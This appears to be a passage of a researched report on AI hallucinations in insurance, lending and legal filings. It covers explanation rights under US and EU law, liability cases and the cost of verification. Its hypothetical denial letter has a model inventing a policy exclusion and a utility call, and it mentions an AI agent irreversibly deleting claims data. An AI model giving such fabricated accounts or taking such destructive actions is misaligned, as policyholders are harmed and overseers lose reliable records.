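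The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the bureau did not dispute the documents' content or conclusions, and gave only the general explanation that its current policy is not to issue guidance. A lender can now argue for a looser reading without contradicting the bureau's published position, and may expect less federal enforcement. But a court would still start from Regulation B, which requires specific reasons, and its commentary, which requires those reasons to be accurate.

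National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes a state law that adds duties for firms when automated technology materially influences consequential decisions. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the firm must make additional disclosures to the consumer. The consumer can also correct inaccurate personal data and request human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

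### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people additional rights when a firm makes a decision about them solely by automated means and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22.

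The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. Dun & Bradstreet gave her only a limited explanation. One question for Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the court, was how to verify that such an explanation is accurate and consistent with the rating (*Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour*, 2024).

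On February 27, 2025, CJEU (2025) held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. According to the CJEU press release, the explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

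A language model's rationale could be plausible and still fail this standard if it is not faithful. The test for an unfaithful rationale is to rerun the application with one fact changed. This would also give the customer the kind of explanation the court suggested.

The dispute also concerned trade secrets, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* explains. A company cannot refuse an explanation simply by invoking them. The court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Someone outside the company can therefore check the details even when the customer cannot see them.

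Human involvement can take a decision outside these rules, but it doesn't always. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if another firm "draws strongly" on it. An insurer whose employees approve every recommendation without examining the case might therefore struggle to show that those employees make the decision. The GDPR also protects people and not companies, so an incorporated shop could not rely on it as CK did.

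Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and most that assess people's creditworthiness. Firms that use them must keep the systems' logs for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike under the GDPR, the decision need not be solely automated.

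An amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from most of these duties. But it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so customers probably cannot make much use of it before the duties begin.

Property insurance for a shop is not on the Act's high-risk list. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) gave national supervisors guidance on AI systems used for such insurance in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). The opinion explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to technology that was rare or did not exist when legislators wrote that law. It covers topics including record-keeping, explainability and human oversight.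 GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector* notes that the expected documentation includes the reasons for decisions. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* emphasizes that the opinion adds no requirements and does not extend the Act's high-risk duties to other insurance systems.

### Logs at broker-dealers

US securities regulators focus more on prompts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. FINRA added a section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to McGuireWoods (2025), the most common use FINRA observed was summarizing and extracting information from large volumes of data. FINRA lists hallucinations among the risks firms should consider.

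Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the monitoring practices, which include logging prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors. GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* confirms that these practices create no new rules, although FINRA will examine how firms manage AI. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and records apply whatever technology a firm uses.

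A log like this would have let an examiner see that the prompt for the Maple Street letter contained no policy text and that software had already marked the claim for denial. But a log of a model's input would not show which part of that input decided a case.

### Who answers for an invented statement

When a chatbot gives a customer false information, the firm that runs it may have to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought a full-price ticket and applied after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow.

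Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

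The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Negligent misrepresentation also requires the customer to have reasonably relied on the false statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt bought a ticket because of what the chatbot told him. The owner of Maple Street Market would have a similar argument if they gave up a valid claim because of exclusion 7(c). If they disputed the letter immediately, they would more naturally sue for payment under the policy.

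Later the same month, a German court reached a similar result in a case that did not involve a language model. The Regional Court of Kiel held a business information service liable after its software wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court ruled that the service was responsible even though the process was automatic.

Readers who know that a statement is unreliable may have a weaker case. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist did not believe the claim and soon established that it was false. A warning that AI may make mistakes would probably protect an insurer less than it protects the developer of a general-purpose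 chatbot, because the insurer issues a denial letter on its own authority and about its own policy.

### Bad faith and the disclosure of prompts

US courts also require insurers to treat their policyholders fairly. An insurer that unreasonably refuses a valid claim for $18,400, for example, may be liable for bad faith and could owe much more than that in damages. Depending on the state, these can include compensation for emotional distress and punitive damages.

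The legal tests vary by state. In *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required the policyholder to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its denial, and that it knew this or recklessly disregarded it. An invented exclusion is not a reasonable basis. Whether the insurer was reckless would depend on what it knew. If a careful reviewer missed an isolated error, that might be only negligence. But if testing had revealed invented exclusions and the insurer still sent letters without giving the model the policy, it would be harder for the insurer to call the error innocent.

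California puts more weight on the investigation. In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), its Supreme Court held that an insurer cannot reasonably deny a claim without thoroughly investigating the basis for the denial. A fluent account of a call to the utility would not meet that requirement if nobody had made the call.

The insurer might later discover the genuine exclusion for poor maintenance. Some states restrict an insurer's ability to change its grounds once a dispute has begun, but in *Waller v. Truck Insurance Exchange* (1995), California's Supreme Court held that an insurer does not automatically give up a defense by leaving it out of the denial. The new ground might defeat the claim for payment, but the explanation in the first letter would still be inaccurate.

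*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* shows that plaintiffs can challenge how an insurer made a decision as well as the reason it gave. Families allege that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to end payment for patients' care. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed and dismissed the others. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true, and nH Predict is a prediction tool, not a language model.

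They need the insurer's records for that. In US litigation, each side can generally obtain relevant, unprivileged material, and claim files are standard evidence in bad-faith cases. Few courts seem to have ruled specifically on insurers' claim-handling prompts. The closest comparison is an adjuster's notes, which courts usually treat as ordinary business records and not as preparation for a lawsuit. By that reasoning, the policyholder could obtain the prompt that instructed a model to deny the Maple Street claim.

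Prompts written by lawyers may have more protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a copyright case, a federal court in California treated prompts that lawyers had written for their investigation as protected work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. But an insurer could not necessarily hide routine claims work by asking a lawyer to write the prompts. In *Cedell v. Farmers* (2013), Washington's Supreme Court presumed that attorney-client privilege does not cover adjusting a policyholder's claim, though an insurer can overcome that presumption for genuine legal advice.

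Insurers that keep fewer logs in response may weaken their own defense. Without a log, an insurer could not show that it had given the model the correct policy, and courts can penalize a party that destroys relevant electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. Litigation can also expose errors in lawyers' own use of AI, such as the invented citations in filings against State Farm.

### Whether existing rules are enough

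Insurers can reasonably argue that they do not need separate AI rules. The law already requires an accurate explanation of a denial, whether a person or a machine writes it, and state regulators can examine insurers and penalize violations. A second standard for AI could add paperwork without making denial letters more accurate, and could discourage tools that help adjusters find the right policy provision.

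Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticized NAIC's evaluation tool before the pilot. In comments NAIC published, the American Council of Life Insurers asked for a narrower tool and suggested a separate one for examining companies' finances. It argued that a narrower focus would increase consumers' confidence and give insurers a clear and uniform standard.

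Regulators accepted some of the industry's points in version 7.0. They can now leave simple predictive models out of the supplement, and they limited the questions about data to high-risk models. They kept the questions about employees' unsanctioned use of AI, which insurers fear could cover routine office tools. Insurers also object that the definition of an adverse consumer impact could include lawful decisions, such as raising a premium. That objection is fair, because an adverse decision can have a true and well-documented reason.

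The case for stricter rules is that existing ones depend heavily on someone noticing the error. An owner who believes in exclusion 7(c) has no reason to complain. If the owner does complain, the regulator may find one bad letter but no general business practice. Most rules on claim files also predate language models and don't mention prompts, retrieved passages or model versions. An insurer could therefore keep what it considers a complete file without saving the evidence needed to trace an invented reason.

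Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, told the August meeting that a chatbot's hallucination is fundamentally correctable because someone at the insurer can supply the right information. He contrasted it with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes claims data. The deletion may be the greater threat to the company's survival, but a false denial can be corrected only if someone discovers it before the owner gives up.

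States continue to act while Congress is stalled. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to. California's insurance commissioner has begun collecting views on safeguards, and a public workshop is scheduled for December 15 (California Department of Insurance, *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*, 2026).

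The letter about exclusion 7(c) would already be unlawful under California's rules, so a new ban on false reasons would add little there. A narrower rule could do more by requiring insurers to keep records of each denial that AI helped to produce, including the prompt, the policy text the model received, the model version and the name of any reviewer. The owner of Maple Street Market can read the policy and find that exclusion 7(c) does not exist, but only the insurer's records can show that the two earlier claims led to the denial.

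## What checking costs, and whether a good accuracy record can replace it

The owner of Maple Street Market can check exclusion 7(c) in about a minute, because the denial letter gives its number and the owner has the policy. The claim that the utility confirmed where the surge began is harder to check, because the letter gives no name, date or document. The owner would have to phone the utility and find someone who knows what a colleague told an insurer weeks ago. Even if that person has no record of a call, the claim could still be true.

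Ungrounded claims tend to take more work to check because the reader doesn't know where to look, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the claim false.

### Looking up a source or searching for one

Suppose, for illustration, that an answer contains 12 claims, that reading a cited passage takes 1 minute, and that searching for support takes 10.

| | Time to check one answer | Time to check 40 answers |
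|---|---|---|
| All 12 claims cite a passage | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
| Nine cite a passage and three do not | 39 minutes | 26 hours |
| None cites a passage | 120 minutes | 80 hours |

An underwriter could check 40 fully cited answers in a working day. A mixed answer takes 39 minutes to check, and 30 of those go to its three unsourced claims. An underwriter in a hurry would therefore save the most time by skipping those three, even though they most need checking.

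Those ten minutes may also settle nothing. Suppose 80 percent of a system's unsourced claims are true, and a search finds support for 70 percent of the true ones and for none of the false ones. After a failed search, the chance that the claim is true is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.55

The underwriter's confidence in the claim has fallen from 80 percent to 55, so the underwriter can neither accept the claim nor call it false. A cited passage lets the underwriter quickly check the narrower question of whether the source supports the claim. If it doesn't, the underwriter can send the answer back without finding out whether the claim is true.

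A citation doesn't always make an answer much faster to check. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia without one, and a citation to the whole of a 143-page guidebook saves little time.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares checking an AI's answer with solving a maze. Someone who wants to know whether a maze has a way out may have to try every route, but if a program draws a route, they only have to follow it. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check. If the drawn route runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

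Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They reviewed results on 29 decision tasks. On all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed this benefit, and on those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced the same benefit without an explanation. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, so an independent judge might have found a less clear split.

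Showing a passage is not always enough to verify an AI's answer. If a trusted source says Einstein was born in Ulm, highlighting that sentence settles where he was born. But in another example, an AI classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The guidebook page that accepts small groceries could mislead an underwriter in the same way if a later page excludes deep fryers.

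### How small error rates add up

If each claim has a probability q of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 percent and 30 claims, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

| Claims that are wrong | Answers of 12 claims with an error | Answers of 30 claims with an error | Answers of 100 claims with an error |
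|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

Real errors are not fully independent, but the formula can come close. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi in *AgenticFinBench*, it predicts a hallucinated claim in about 45 percent of answers, and the measured share was 41.7 percent.

At the same error rate, errors that occur in groups affect fewer answers. If 1 percent of claims were wrong and every faulty 30-claim answer contained five wrong claims, only 6 percent of answers would be faulty. An invented floor area could produce such a group, because the shop's eligibility and premium might both depend on it. Looking up the floor area would then expose several errors at once.

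Errors also differ in importance. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers of research papers suggested leaving minor citations to AI and checking for themselves the ones that a paper's framing depends on. An underwriter who checked only Maple Street Market's grocery area would take a minute to find the error that matters. But someone has to decide which claims are decisive, and if the model does, it could leave out the broker's note that influenced it.

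### Whether people open the sources

In everyday search, people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and only 1 percent of visits to those pages led to a click on a cited source. The study counted only the first three cited links, and many searches don't matter enough for people to check the answer. Still, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an overview was present, compared with 15 percent when there was none.

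People check more when asked for the right answer. In the preregistered experiment on explanations and sources mentioned earlier, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) also recorded who opened the links. They gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a fictional assistant's answer, which was wrong half the time. Half of the assistant's answers came with three links to real, relevant pages.

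Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened one on all four questions that had links. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) likewise reports that people differ in how much they over-rely or under-rely on a chatbot, though it doesn't identify the causes.

| | Did not open a link | Opened a link |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 1.08 minutes | 2.11 minutes |
| Participant right when the assistant was right | 74.8% | 81.7% |
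| Participant right when the assistant was wrong | 24.2% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to open a link, so opening one may not have caused the whole difference. Even those who opened a link accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers. The links led to whole pages, and displaying a passage might have helped more.

Adding an explanation also removed most of the benefit of links. Participants agreed with 78.2 percent of wrong answers that had neither links nor an explanation, 68.2 percent of those with links alone, and 76.9 percent of those with both. Some explanations contradicted the answer. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of South Americans in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted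 themselves, compared with 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent.

The links seem to have widened the trust gap too. For correct answers without an explanation, links raised participants' average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale, although participants opened one only 28 percent of the time. If links had affected only the participants who opened them, those participants' confidence would have had to rise by about 3.4 points. Many participants therefore probably became more confident because of links to pages they had not read. The pages happened to be sound, but participants could not know that without opening them.

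In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. On every system, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, while their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, and hovering and clicking are imperfect measures of attention.

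Professional reviewers don't always check references either. In a survey of researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Yet 31 of the 75 authors who used AI said they encountered invented citations often or very often.

### The State Farm filings

In August 2026, lawyers defending State Farm admitted that they had cited nonexistent cases in court. The owner of a fire-damaged house in Carson, California, had sued the insurer for bad faith. According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI hallucinated case law in insurance company’s filings*, the lawyers cited a supposed 1996 California Supreme Court decision for the principle that each insurance claim depends on its own facts, and a supposed 2014 case to argue that State Farm did not have to cover all the damage.

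One of the lawyers, from the outside firm Musick, Peeler & Garrett, told the court she had used a legal AI product called Irys and had not checked the citations. *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the homeowner's lawyers found the errors while preparing for trial. A judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the state bar (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*).

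The effort of checking doesn't explain this failure very well. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database in a minute or two, and because the databases are extensive, failing to find a California Supreme Court decision is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Nobody on this lawyer's side checked the citations, perhaps because she assumed that a product made for lawyers would not invent cases, or because she ran out of time.

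The homeowner's lawyers had the skill and a strong reason to check, but opponents don't always catch such errors. The *Los Angeles Times* article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute over a Labrador in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings and in a draft order, which the judge signed.

A partial check can also miss the fault. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that a lawyer who had used Claude to draft a motion told a federal judge he had reviewed the cited cases for relevance but had not double-checked the quotations, some of which were fake. The ABA Journal covered another case, in which the judicial officer found two errors in a brief and an associate assured him that the lawyers had "addressed and updated" the citations. He did not learn that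 AI had produced the errors until after he ordered the lawyers to explain why he should not sanction them.

By March 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected 1,174 court cases involving AI hallucinations, about 750 of them from the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026) reports that six courts noted fake citations or quotations in one day. It adds that courts miss many others, or notice them without commenting. The counts therefore show that lawyers' checks fail repeatedly, but not what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabrications.

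### Automatic checks

If people rarely check, software could do some of the checking for them. Some methods look for signs that the model is uncertain, and others look for missing evidence.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested compares two answers. Semantic entropy extends the idea to a larger number. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "3,200 square feet" and "about 3,200 sq ft" count as the same, and then calculates how spread out they are:

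H = −Σ p(C) × log₂ p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C, and Σ means summing over all the groups. If every answer falls in one group, H is 0. Suppose a model is asked for Maple Street Market's grocery area ten times and answers 3,200 five times, 4,100 three times and 2,800 twice. H is then about 1.49, which suggests the model is guessing. As with the two-answer safeguard, comparing only the decisions would hide this variation.

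Asking the model the same question repeatedly can miss a consistent error. Suppose the model has a 95 percent chance of answering 3,200 because that is a typical size for a neighborhood grocery. Five answers will then all be 3,200 about 77 percent of the time. Repeating the question measures how much the model's answers vary but adds no evidence about the shop.

A probe is a small program that developers train on a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer will be wrong. It can be fast, since it may need only one answer, but it requires access to the model's internals and training on answers that somebody has already checked. A probe trained this way mainly detects uncertainty or unfamiliarity, so it could miss the invented floor area if the model processes groceries and cafes as familiar subjects. Developers could also train a probe to predict whether the input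 contains the needed fact, which would be closer to a test for missing evidence.

A second model can look for unsupported claims by comparing each claim with the evidence set. The auditor in *AgenticFinBench* did this and agreed with experts on about 92 percent of claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims lack support, and the second model correctly classifies 92 percent of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It would flag 46 unsupported claims and 76 supported ones. A reviewer would then examine 122 claims instead of 1,000, but would miss four unsupported ones.

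| Check | What it mainly detects | How the invented 3,200 could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing repeated answers | Uncertainty | The model gives 3,200 every time |
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty | The model gives 3,200 every time, or the software groups answers by decision |
| Probe of internal activity | Usually uncertainty | The subject is familiar to the model |
| Model judging support | Missing evidence | The judge mistakes the rule about floor area for a source of the figure |

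A judge's verdicts also depend on the passages it receives, as the 57 changed verdicts in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* showed. Even an accurate judge tests only whether a claim is grounded, not whether the evidence is true or the rationale is faithful. The reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* were reluctant to rely fully on AI checks because they were unsure how reliable they were.

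An insurer may not need a model to check known requirements. Ordinary software can block any grocery application that has no recorded grocery area, however confident the model is.

### What it takes to establish an accuracy record

An insurer could argue that it doesn't need to check individual answers if its system is right often enough. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is uncertain, following the AI is the sensible choice, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. Fok and Weld call this "strategy-graded" reliance, because it judges the decision to rely on the AI by what the person could expect beforehand.

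An accuracy record can replace checking only if the accuracy figure is trustworthy. If a system's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of checking n random cases and finding no error would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. An insurer that checks 299 random cases and finds no error can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. To allow for one error in the sample, it would have to plan to check 473 cases. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, it would need 2,995 cases without an error.

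Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would make at least one error in 299 cases about 78 percent of the time.

With 12 claims per case and the times used earlier, checking every claim in 299 cases would take about 60 hours if every claim cited a passage and about 600 hours if none did. An insurer that makes 20,000 decisions a year would be checking only 1.5 percent of them. But the result applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. To show the same thing separately for each of the 127 types of business in the Brigham Young guidebook, the insurer would need almost 38,000 cases.

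These checks also need their own evidence. To count the acceptance of Maple Street Market as correct, somebody has to find out how large its grocery area is. If the insurer instead compares the system's decisions with its underwriters' decisions, it measures only agreement, and the system and the underwriters could both be wrong. Later outcomes only partly help, because an insurer never learns what claims a rejected shop would have made.

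A record of correct decisions also leaves out the reasons for them. If the AI invents a figure of 3,200 square feet and the shop happens to be that size, the answer counts as a success.

### A more accurate system or a more checkable one

Suppose one system is right 99 percent of the time, but nobody can spot its errors when the insurer makes the decision. A second system is right 96 percent of the time, and a reviewer can trace its errors to the evidence. In 10,000 decisions, the first makes 100 errors and the second makes 400. The second system leaves fewer errors only if review catches more than 300 of its 400, which is more than 75 percent.

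| Share of errors that review catches | Errors left by the checkable system | Errors left by the more accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 40 | 100 |

The experiments give little reason to assume that review would reach 75 percent. In Kim and colleagues' study, even participants who opened a link rejected only 37 percent of wrong answers, though they were not specialists and the questions were deliberately hard. Roy and Singh's software critic helped detect 27 of 30 contradictions, or 90 percent, but the researchers had planted them. An insurer could measure its own rate by adding known errors to its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they find.

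Reviewers can also reverse correct decisions. If they catch 90 percent of the errors, the checkable system has 60 fewer errors after review than the other system. It loses that lead if reviewers wrongly overturn more than 60 of its 9,600 correct decisions, or about one in 160. Reviewing 10,000 cases at 12 minutes each would also take 2,000 hours.

Even a poor system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80 percent of the time uses an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time but gives explanations that show perfectly whether it is right. The person accepts its correct answers and solves the other problems alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Few real explanations are that clear, and even then the AI adds only two percentage points.

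If the only aim is to minimize errors, the more accurate system will often be the better choice. But what happens after the decision also depends on whether an error can be traced. An insurer may never learn about an error that leaves no trace, whereas it can correct a traceable one when a customer complains and use it to find others with the same cause.

### One applicant's case and changing conditions

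An accuracy rate describes a group of cases, and the relevant group for a particular applicant may be much smaller than the one the insurer measured. In the Brigham Young study, plain RAG with GPT-5.2 was right on 95.3 percent of compliant applications, but on only 53.5 percent of those where the decisive fact was missing everywhere. If 98 percent of an insurer's applications were compliant and 2 percent lacked the decisive fact, the system would be right 94.5 percent of the time overall, but that figure would badly overstate its reliability for Maple Street Market.

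The insurer could improve its reporting by giving accuracy separately for applications with missing facts, but no division into groups would completely settle an individual case. Fok and Weld describe two borrowers with identical loan applications, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A rate can justify treating them alike when the application is all the lender has, but it can't show which one will repay. The denial of Maple Street Market's claim is different because the policy is available and shows whether exclusion 7(c) exists. Even if 99 percent of the insurer's letters were accurate, the law would still require a true reason for this denial.

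An accuracy record also describes past performance, which may not continue if the insurer changes its guidebook, the developer updates the model, or a new broker sends a different kind of applicant. *AgenticFinBench* found that the harness had a strong effect on results, which suggests that even a change of tools or settings could make an old record misleading.

Regular sampling can catch some of these changes, but slowly. Suppose an insurer checks 100 random cases a month and investigates if it finds three or more errors. If the error rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, it will investigate in about 58 percent of months. If the rate stays at 1 percent, it will still investigate in about 8 percent of months.

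### Opaque tools in medicine and lending

Doctors and lenders already rely on tools whose workings they can't fully explain. A doctor can prescribe a drug because trials show that it helps, even if nobody understands exactly how. A lender can use a statistical credit score because past scores predicted repayment. It would be inconsistent to accept this but demand that a language model be transparent.

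The comparison is a good argument against the view that a firm must understand every step inside a model. Fok and Weld's review suggests that such understanding may do little for individual decisions. It includes studies of sepsis treatment and lending in which explanations of how a model weighed its inputs did not help people do better than both the model and their own unaided judgment.

A reviewer can trace a claim to its evidence without understanding the model. An underwriter can check a figure of 3,200 square feet against the application without knowing how the model produced it. Likewise, a lender can have a complete record of the data that went into an opaque credit score. In the United States, the lender must give accurate reasons for refusing credit even when the score is opaque.

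Validation is also easier when a tool has a narrow task. A trial tests a specific drug at specific doses in defined groups of patients, and a credit score is one prediction that lenders can compare with later repayments. A language model that writes a denial letter makes many different statements, which could be wrong in different ways. A good record on whether to pay claims would not show that the model is accurate about which exclusions a policy contains or whom the insurer contacted.

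An insurer could come to rely on a language model with a narrow task much as it does on these tools. If the model only sorted incoming claims into categories such as spoilage and fire damage, the staff who handled each claim would soon notice a wrong label, and the insurer could build up a record of the model's accuracy with little extra work. But the insurer would not learn of an error in the letter to Maple Street Market unless somebody checked exclusion 7(c) against the policy.
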